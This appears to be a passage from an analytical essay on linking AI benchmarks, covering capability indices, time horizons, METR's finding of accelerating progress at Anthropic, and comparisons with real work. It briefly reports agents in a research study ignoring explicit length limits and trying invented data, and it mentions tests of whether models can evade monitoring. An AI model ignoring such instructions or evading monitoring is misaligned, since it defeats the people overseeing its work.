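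If the construct has changed, equating and calibration can't be used, however good the statistics. Concordance may still work when the constructs are close, but it needs a large, well-defined population that took both tests. The makers of the SAT and ACT had hundreds of thousands of students, while AI evaluators have a few dozen systems, many of them successive versions of the same model. The population of AI systems is also poorly defined, since "the top 10% of AI systems" depends on which systems someone chose to test. Prediction is therefore the only way left to link MMLU scores and the time horizon.

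### What equating requires

Holland and Dorans give five conditions for equating. The tests must measure the same construct and be equally reliable. The conversion must be symmetrical, so that converting a score and converting it back returns the original. It must be equitable, meaning test-takers have no reason to prefer one test to the other. It must also be the same in every subgroup of test-takers.

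Equity is hard to achieve when one test is less reliable than the other. A student who is slightly too weak to pass has a better chance on the less reliable test, because luck affects the score more. Similarly, a developer whose model is just below some threshold would prefer the noisier suite. The psychometrician Frederic Lord showed in 1980 that perfect equity is possible only if both tests are free of error or so alike that nobody needs to equate them. In practice, exam boards treat the conditions as ideals and ask how far a link falls short.

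The subgroup condition is the easiest to check. An exam board can work out the conversion separately for men and women and see whether the results agree. An AI evaluator can do the same for each developer's models. If Claude models scoring 80% on an old test had horizons of four hours, and Gemini models with the same score had horizons of two hours, a single conversion would be wrong for both.

When METR moved to version 1.1 of its suite, one model's time horizon fell by more than half and another's rose by more than half, so even a calibration between the two versions needs more than a single multiplier. A conversion that stretches the scale at both ends might work, but the 14 models METR re-estimated are few for fitting one.

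### Why US school tests could not share a scale

In 1997 the US Congress debated President Clinton's plan for voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. States and school districts already used many different tests. Congress asked the National Research Council whether a statistical link could make scores on those tests comparable with one another and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of what pupils know. If so, a new national test would be less necessary.

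The council's committee answered in *Uncommon Measures* (1999) that it was not feasible to put the full array of state and commercial tests on a single scale, or to report individual pupils' scores from all those tests on the scale of the federal survey. The obstacles were mostly in the tests themselves, which differed in content, format and margin of error. Schools also used them for different purposes and attached different consequences to the results. The committee accepted that someone might link two particular tests under limited conditions, but the conclusions anyone could draw would still depend on all these factors.

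A test's consequences matter because they change how people prepare for it. If schools start to drill pupils for one test and not the other, scores on the first rise faster than knowledge does, and last year's conversion produces scores that are too high. AI companies do the same when they train for popular benchmarks, so a link fitted before a benchmark became popular will overrate models later trained for it.

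AI evaluators have one advantage over the committee, because they can run one model on 40 benchmarks, whereas no pupil could sit 40 exams in a week.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes advantage of this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale for models that took different benchmarks. The announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes it as a composite of nearly 40 of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method in December 2025. The formula is

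score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic curve, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. As in item response theory, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, but here a whole benchmark takes the place of a single question and its percentage score takes the place of a probability.

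The paper's data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The benchmarks include language tests from the 2010s, MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Epoch AI ran a few of the benchmarks with a consistent set-up and took the other results from outside sources, whose set-ups varied.

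A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI rescales these values for its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

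Models tested on more than one benchmark serve as the anchors. A model tested on both an easy and a medium benchmark links those two, and a model tested on both the medium benchmark and a hard one links the hard one to the others. The fit does not use release dates, yet the capability of the leading models rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

### A link that works

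In an invented example, three systems take an old test with difficulty 0 and a new test with difficulty 3. Both tests have a slope of 1.

| Ability | Score on the old test | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |

The gap between the tests is 45 percentage points for the weakest system, 61 for the middle one and 25 for the strongest, so subtracting a fixed number from an old score won't give the new one. In log-odds, the gap is 3 for every system. The middle system, for example, has log-odds of 2 on the old test and −1 on the new one. The six percentages are enough to work out that the new test is three log-odds units harder.

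A fourth system took only the new test and scored 50%. Its ability must be 3, so it should score about 95% on the old test. An evaluator can therefore compare it with systems that took only the old test.

Converting from a saturated test is much less exact. By the same formula, a system with 98% on the old test should score 71% on the new one, and a system with 99% should score 83%. A one-point difference on the old test, which a few faulty questions could cause, becomes a 12-point difference on the new one.

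### A second ability that only the new test needs

Now suppose the new test also requires keeping to a plan over hundreds of steps, which the old test doesn't. The true formula for the new test is σ(C + P − 3), where C is general ability and P is planning. The first three systems all happen to have P = 0, so the link fits them perfectly.

Another developer trains a system, the "planner", specifically for long tasks. Its general ability is only 2, but its planning ability is also 2. It scores 88% on the old test and 73% on the new one.

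| Scores the evaluator has | What the link implies | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Old test only (88%) | Ability 2, so 27% on the new test | 73% on the new test |
| New test only (73%) | Ability 4, so 98% on the old test | 88% on the old test |
| Both | Ability of about 3.95 | General ability 2, planning 2 |

In the last row, the least-squares fit gives an ability of almost 4, rather than a compromise of around 3, because the old test is nearly saturated. An ability of 4 predicts an old score 10 percentage points away from the planner's actual one, while an ability of 2 predicts a new score 46 points away. The old score therefore hardly affects the result, even though it is the only direct evidence that the planner is no better than the middle system at the older kind of question.

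The reverse case is just as misleading. A system with a general ability of 4 and a planning ability of −2 would score 98% on the old test and 27% on the new one, and the fit would give it about 2.2. The index would place it far below the planner, although it is much better at everything the old test measures.

The problem appears only when both tests are given to systems whose mix of abilities differs from that of the first three. This is a good reason to check the link separately for each developer's models.

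### Signs of a second ability in real scores

Ho and colleagues found such differences in their data. Their fit underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had already analysed much the same scores and found that two components explained most of the variation. One was general ability, and the other, which he called "Claudiness", was a profile of strong coding with weak vision and maths.

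A larger study supports the same conclusion. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. A single general ability predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.90, and adding a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks raised this to 0.95. Six unrelated abilities with no general one also reached 0.95, but described the correlations between benchmarks worst of the six structures. The best description was therefore a general ability plus one specific to each benchmark. Many of the entries are variants of a few base models, so they provide less evidence than 4,000 independent models would.

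A single scale can still be useful. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' fitted values explained 71% of the variation between models on average, and on those with more than 40 scores, 81%. But the values were fitted to those same scores, so this is an easy check to pass. The ranking also matches users' impressions, but that check is easy too, since almost any average would put GPT-5 above o3.

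In a harder check, Ho and colleagues used a random 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a line predicting the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability, then tested the line on the other 40%. It explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). A similar line based on GPQA Diamond's science questions reached 0.75, and the median across 18 benchmarks was 0.62. The line based on SWE-bench Verified was less accurate than guessing the average horizon for every model, although that benchmark's tasks are among the closest to METR's. Many of these comparisons rest on very few models, including FrontierMath's R² of 0.97, which came from only about ten.

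### What average scores leave out

The index uses one score per model on each benchmark, so a model's results on roughly 16,000 MMLU questions count as a single observation. Ho and colleagues chose this because many benchmarks have no public results for individual questions. Readers therefore cannot use the index to find faulty questions or to see when two models that both scored 60% solved quite different problems.

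The curve also runs from 0 to 100%, but guessing and faulty answer keys keep scores on many real benchmarks within a narrower range. A model at MMLU's practical ceiling of 93% therefore still appears to have room to improve. Nearly all models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, which leaves little information about how hard those benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

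Another limit is that the result depends on how the data is divided into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers are the same. In the invented example, listing the old test ten times would move the planner from 3.95 to 3.5. A developer that publishes several variants of a test its models do well on could therefore gain points without improving the models.

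Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, try to prevent this. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which fills about 10% of the possible combinations. They fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, much as Ho and colleagues do, but give less weight to benchmarks that resemble others. A language model turns each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, and the closeness of two lists gives a similarity k between 0 and 1. The weight of benchmark i is then

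weight_i = 1 / (k_i1 + k_i2 + … + k_in)

The sum includes the benchmark's similarity to itself, which is 1, so a benchmark unlike any other has a sum of 1 and keeps its full weight. Two identical listings each have a sum of 2, so each gets half the weight and together they count as one benchmark.

When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weights and 0.63 places under the new weights. At first, the method failed when models reported different copies. If three near-identical tests share one unit of weight and a developer reports only one of them for its model, the skill gets a third of its intended weight in that model's score. Calculating each model's weights from the benchmarks it reported fixed this in the controlled tests.

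The weights did not improve prediction. In the stricter of two comparisons, the average rank correlation with held-out benchmarks was 0.839 with the new weights and 0.840 with equal ones. Using the whole pool of benchmarks instead of a curated set of ten helped more, raising the correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. Descriptions also may not reliably show what a test measures. In Desai and colleagues' study of 56 benchmarks, those with the same label often gave conflicting results.

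Lin and Lin use the term "score equating" for putting benchmarks on a common scale. Under Holland and Dorans's conditions, this step is at most calibration, and only to the extent that the benchmarks measure the same construct.

### Five index points per doubling

The index and the time horizon have risen together closely enough to give a rule of thumb. About five ECI points go with each doubling of the 80% time horizon. Ho and colleagues' line for the 50% horizon is similar:

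horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

A doubling takes about 0.19 units of capability (ln(2) / 3.69). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the public index, so 0.19 units is about 4.5 points on the index.

Before using the rule as a conversion table, readers can check it against models with known results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared several models using Anthropic's version of the index. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, listed the values as 127 for GPT-4o, 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 149 for o3. The table compares the growth that the rule implies with the growth in METR's 50% horizons.

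| From | To | Index points | Growth by the rule | Growth on METR's old suite | Growth on METR's new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 6.1-fold | 6.1-fold | 11-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 9 | 3.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.1-fold |
| GPT-4o | o3 | 22 | 21-fold | 10-fold | 24-fold |

The comparison is rough, because it compares 50% horizons with a rule for 80% horizons, and a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch AI's. The rule still gets the order and general size of the changes right, though it is off by up to a factor of two on individual steps. Both suites show a smaller step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 than the rule predicts. This would make sense if Claude models are better at software than their index scores suggest, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish that.

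The rule is a prediction, because the index covers maths, science questions and images as well as software, and so doesn't measure the same thing as METR's suite. The rule also depends on which score is being predicted. If a line that predicts horizons from the index gives five index points per doubling of the horizon and has an R² of 0.85, the best line for predicting the index from horizons gives about 4.25 points per doubling. The rule probably also differs between developers.

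Its errors can also be large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an index score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At five points per doubling, that interval covers a 2.6-fold range of horizons, before adding any error in the rule. The prediction is useful as a first guess about a model METR hasn't tested. But it would be circular to count that guess as a new measurement of the horizon or as evidence that the two measures agree.

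### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, METR relied on an index of this kind to judge whether AI development was speeding up. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that the models' capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

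Almost no single benchmark could support such an estimate, because a test that separated the models of 2024 is usually too easy for those of 2026. The estimate depends on links between benchmarks, and most of those links are not public. The online summary *Epoch AI* describes Anthropic's index as using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The index's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because too few results connect the internal and public data.

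A claim about acceleration also depends on an interval scale, where every point represents the same amount of progress. If a point near the top of the index represented two thirds as much progress as a point lower down, the real acceleration would be about 1.3.

The second ability in the invented example could have a similar effect. Suppose general ability grows by 1 unit every year and planning by 0.9, and only newer benchmarks require planning. The index would rise by 1 unit a year while the old benchmarks dominate it and by 1.9 once the new ones do. Its growth rate would nearly double although neither ability had sped up. There is no public evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but ruling it out would require the scores on each benchmark.

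METR's estimate depended heavily on its choices of method and data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models are too low, or because those models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. The second explanation would violate the subgroup condition, because the same score would mean more ability in Anthropic's models than in others.

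The selection of models matters too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* makes the same reservation about the speed-up of 2024. METR's other warning, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, applies more to Anthropic than to the industry as a whole. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index had been growing almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so METR's baseline falls in a period that was already fast for leading models.

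That earlier acceleration also appeared in METR's time horizons, where Epoch AI estimated it at 40% from October 2024. Two measures that agree are stronger evidence than one, but Lewis suggests that a shared flaw in the measurements could explain both results. Developers and evaluators choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so the tests are not independent of the systems they measure.

Ho and colleagues tested how well their method distinguishes acceleration from noise in an index. In simulated data where the speed of progress doubled and noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two or three months. In simulations with no change, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which then need to be checked against other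 evidence. METR had a year of data and used a different analysis, so 38% is not the chance that its finding is false.

METR had other evidence, including interviews and data on training. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. On the public evidence, some acceleration is likely, since even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above 1. The case for a full doubling depends much more on Anthropic's index and on METR's judgment of material that outsiders can't see. The index also can't show what caused the acceleration, so METR based its guess that AI itself accounts for about 80% of it on the other evidence.

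### An index as a limit on development

Some AI companies are now considering using measures of this kind to limit development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular skills. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

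Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss doesn't reflect the gains from that later training. According to IT之家, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

An index fits this purpose better, but a limit would change the incentives behind the scores. Companies normally want high scores and report the benchmarks that suit them. Under a limit they would want low scores, and could leave out a strong result or try less hard to get the best from a model. The links would then need refitting, because systems tested to impress customers and systems tested to stay below a limit are different populations. Kaplan proposes combining benchmark indices with direct tests of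 whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies.

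## Comparing both kinds of test with real work

SWE-bench Verified and METR's time horizon may rank two systems in opposite orders. If the tests measure different properties, both rankings can be right, and neither test can show that the other is wrong. Someone choosing between the systems can decide which score to rely on by picking an outcome outside both tests, known as a criterion, and checking which score predicts it better.

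### Choosing the outcome

The criterion should come from the decision.

| Decision | Possible criterion |
|---|---|
| Let an agent fix bugs unattended | Share of its patches that maintainers merge without changes |
| Let an agent draft fixes for programmers to finish | Programmers' time per merged fix, including repairs |
| Hand research tasks to agents | Share of the staff's own tasks that agents finish without help |
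| Plan how many people to hire | Finished products per employee |

The first two rows can favour different systems, even though they look alike. Suppose maintainers merge 50 of system A's 100 patches unchanged, and each of the rest needs an hour of repair. They merge only 40 of system B's 100 patches unchanged, but each of the rest needs 15 minutes of repair. System A is better for unattended work, but system B is better as an assistant because it leaves programmers with 15 hours of repairs instead of 50.

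The next step is to collect the outcome for systems that were not used to build either test. Test makers often pick tasks that separate the systems available at the time, so results for those systems can make a test look more informative than it is. An evaluator can fit a line relating each test's scores to the outcome for older systems, use each line to predict the outcome for newer systems, and compare the errors.

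Having few systems makes it hard to estimate how well each test's scores correlate with results on real work. With ten systems, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95, which is too wide to distinguish it from another test's 0.6. Predicting the result of each job, instead of each system's average, provides more data.

The criterion a test is compared with can also be a poor measure of real work. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) scores 50 agents on a mixture of benchmark results, adoption, users' opinions and the health of the surrounding software community. For the 11 agents with SWE-bench scores, the correlation between their ranking on this mixture and their ranking on SWE-bench is only 0.25. With so few agents, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Adoption also depends on price and marketing, so a weak correlation with a score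 that includes it is little evidence about whether SWE-bench predicts good work.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that the ranking of agents is much easier to predict than their scores. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, predicted scores in one analysis were worse than guessing the average, yet the predicted ranking still correlated with the true one at above 0.90. A company choosing between two agents needs only their ranking, so it may be able to use a test that would badly mislead a company that needs accurate scores to decide whether to use an agent at all.

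### A proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes that leaderboards rank agents by how well their standing holds up under new conditions. It defines predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranking on the original test and their ranking outside it. Its examples come from AssetOpsBench, in which agents diagnose problems in industrial equipment, such as chillers and pumps, and plan its maintenance.

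Patel and colleagues' evidence includes a competition on this benchmark with 149 teams. Among 20 teams in the planning track, the public ranking correlated at 0.69 with the ranking on hidden tasks, and teams scored an average of 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks. Among 13 teams in the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.45, so they treat that result as only suggestive.

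They propose three checks of increasing difficulty. An evaluator can hold back a random part of the benchmark, rank agents on some types of equipment and test them on another, or reword the tasks without changing their meaning. The random split is the easiest to pass, so passing it means little, and a ranking that fails it is of little use. Results from a related benchmark show how much the harder checks can matter. Agents succeeded on 84.1% of tasks about bearings but 42.7% of tasks about motors, and rewording requests the way a machine operator might phrase them lowered success from 80.6% to 48.6%.

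Patel and colleagues say their position needs these four results to be well supported:

- The two rankings correlate at less than 0.85 on at least two of the three checks.
- Systems in the top three drop out of the top five in at least 10% of the random splits.
- Average score correlates at more than 0.2 with instability, so that high scorers tend to be the less stable ones.
- The top ten under the new ranking and the top ten by average score overlap by less than 0.85, counting the systems on both lists as a share of the systems on either.

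Committing to thresholds in advance is good practice, but two of these are easy to meet. If the two top tens share nine systems, the overlap is 9 out of 11 distinct systems, or 0.82, so a difference of one system is enough to meet the overlap threshold. Random error can also push a correlation below 0.85. Two sets of tasks with a true correlation of 0.9, each with a reliability of 0.9, would have a measured correlation of about 0.81.

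A correlation describes a test and not an agent, so ranking agents requires another formula:

score = α × (average result) − β × (variation in rank across the checks) − γ × (spread of results across tasks)

Patel and colleagues have not set the weights α, β and γ, or run the study needed to set them. They describe the existing evidence as too thin to confirm their position. All three checks also use only AssetOpsBench, because the researchers have no data on outcomes in real plants, such as how often operators override an agent. The checks are best used to screen out bad rankings, since a ranking that changes when the wording does is unlikely to hold in a real plant.

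### The same tasks, reviewed by people

The smallest step from a test towards real work is to keep the tasks and change how the solutions are judged. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The four passing patches all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation.

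The staff estimated that the four patches would need 26 minutes of work each, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on an average issue. The average over all 15 patches was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that had failed. The agent therefore scores zero for unattended work. For assisted work, even its failed patches might have saved time overall, if reading the code took less time than using it saved. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original fixes.

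METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told who wrote them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

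After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. On average, models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests (standard error 2.7 points). The maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke other code or failed to fix the issue.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons, using rough estimates of how long each issue would take a person.

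| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but joint last by the maintainers, who found its code quality much weaker than that of Anthropic's newer models. On METR's own suite, GPT-5's time horizon was about three hours, longer than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer kind of test therefore predicts the maintainers' judgments no better than SWE-bench does, probably because both are scored automatically. Five models are too few to settle this, and the horizons calculated from SWE-bench are unstable because it has few very short or very long tasks.

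The evidence on the rate of progress is much weaker than the evidence on the level. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

Whether test scores or acceptance rose faster depends on the scale. METR's figures imply that test scores averaged about 58% and rose by about 28 points a year, while adjusted acceptance averaged about 33% and rose by about 18 points. Relative to its average, though, acceptance rose slightly faster.

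METR does not conclude that the models were unable to produce mergeable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults. The most recent model in the study dates from September 2025. A similar study with current models might find a smaller gap, and letting them revise their patches would better match how people use them.

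### Work without a quick check

Maintainers' standards for patches are stricter than those of tests, but fixing an issue still has a fairly clear goal. In METR's November update, models fell short on two tasks without one, designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that developers have trained models heavily on coding and maths, where a program can check the answer, and that this training is harder to apply to problems such as choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move to more creative tasks but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

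Kapoor's own group went further in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology. The researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The original authors reviewed the two papers the agents wrote and rejected both. According to the agents' logs, they had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after trying low-quality or invented data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

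Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. But the logs contain evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers' taste, such as agents ignoring explicit limits on paper length. An agent could have a long time horizon and still fail in this way, because METR's original tasks come with a stated goal.

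The cost of a task also affects how closely test results match real work. METR's work on the expenditure horizon had already suggested that agents fall behind people as budgets grow. In its November update, METR found that results on its costlier tasks were closer to the success rates OpenAI reports from its own staff's work.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's figures come from tasks its researchers actually gave to coding agents. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated rate of success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates for particular kinds of work, which OpenAI published in November, vary far more than these.

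| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Coding agents were therefore more reliable at reporting and checking than at some of the programming they were built for. A single time horizon doesn't show this difference, so a manager should first look for the success rate on the kind of job they have in mind.

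These figures are closer to real work than any test suite, but OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed what they delegate as models improved. Such a change can reverse a trend. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy three-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, and staff delegate 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. The overall success rate is 50%. Later the agents succeed on 70% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, but staff now trust them with 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones. The overall rate falls to 40%, although the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

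The bias can also go the other way, because staff may learn which tasks agents handle well and stop delegating the rest. That would raise the success rate without any change in the models. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was stronger.

Google has released less data. The only figure comes from *The Real World vs the Graphs*, in which Naam interprets a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. By Naam's reading, agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

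### From finished tasks to finished products

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial took 19% longer with AI, even though the leading models of the time resolved 40 to 52% of the real issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR used 18 issues from this trial in its study of automatic scoring, and suggested that the extra work on documentation, tests and style could explain part of the slowdown.

When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and they held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. By February 2026, METR thought that AI probably sped programmers up, but had no reliable estimate of how much. It was also exploring a way to estimate the time saved from records of programmers' sessions with coding agents.

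Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not keep pace either. One possible reason is that writing code is only part of making a product. If coding made up 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by about 30%.

Users' valuations suggest larger benefits. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* describes a survey that asked 101 OpenAI researchers what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. This is weak evidence, because the respondents work for a company that sells such agents and did not have to give anything up. The researchers may also be using agents for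 work that nobody would otherwise have done, which a study of time per task would not measure.

If something a test doesn't measure is limiting productivity, the test's failure to predict productivity isn't a flaw. But a time horizon that doubles in four months is no reason to expect output to double as quickly.

### Whether the tasks are too unrealistic

Witkin argues that the time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. The original paper rated METR's longer tasks on 16 "messiness factors", which are features that make real work harder than a tidy test. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of these tasks, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

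The 30% figure is a good reason for caution about how well models perform on messy tasks, though messiness may not be the only cause of the low success rate. If the messier tasks also take people longer, models would do worse on them anyway, so the right comparison is between messy and tidy tasks of the same length. The figure also describes models from early 2025 or before.

Even the messiest of these tasks come with instructions and an automatic score. Lee notes that real tasks are often tied to other tasks and people, that what needs doing may be unclear, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the work well. METR's results on judgment and the two rejected research papers support Witkin here, and suggest that a horizon measured on self-contained tasks shouldn't be applied to work where choosing the problem is most of the job.

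However, "almost nothing" is too strong, because success on OpenAI's tasks also depends on their length. We would not expect this if the effect of length were an artefact of METR's suite. In October, the success rate on OpenAI's tasks fell from 46% to 35% when the estimated length doubled, a drop of 0.46 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues calculated a drop of about 0.33 per doubling for METR's original tasks. Length therefore matters at least as much in one company's real research work as in METR's suite, although it mattered much less in Mertens and colleagues' office tasks.

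### A 33-fold gap

Naam makes a more specific criticism by comparing what the companies report with 80% horizons extrapolated from a capability index. The extrapolation assumes that the horizon doubles about every five points. The extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon is 16 minutes in this calculation and Google's is nine, so the extrapolated horizons must be roughly nine and six hours, respectively.

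Naam blames the selection of test tasks. Evaluators need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut work. The companies' tasks are messier, and some may be ambiguous or impossible. That matters a great deal when the threshold is an 80% success rate, because if 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach it. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

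Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a task, while OpenAI's estimates are for work in its own projects. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors, which would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. In METR's small comparison, maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. Familiarity should help most on tasks as short as the nine- and 16-minute ones, since a newcomer can easily spend that long finding the right file.

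The extrapolated side of the comparison is uncertain too. The nine-hour horizon at 80% success comes from a rule that can be off by a factor of two on a single step between models, not from a measurement by METR. The 80% horizon is also the least settled of METR's numbers, and one reanalysis put it at about a tenth of the published value. If that reanalysis is right, Naam's gap would shrink to about threefold before any allowance for context.

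Delegation could explain some of the rest, because staff may do the easiest short jobs themselves when explaining them would take longer. METR's finding on its costlier tasks suggests that the choice of tasks matters too. These explanations overlap, so multiplying their effects together would overcorrect. Naam is right that nobody should read an extrapolated horizon as the length of task a company can safely hand over, but the 33-fold figure doesn't mean that METR's test is wrong by a factor of 33.

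### Level and trend

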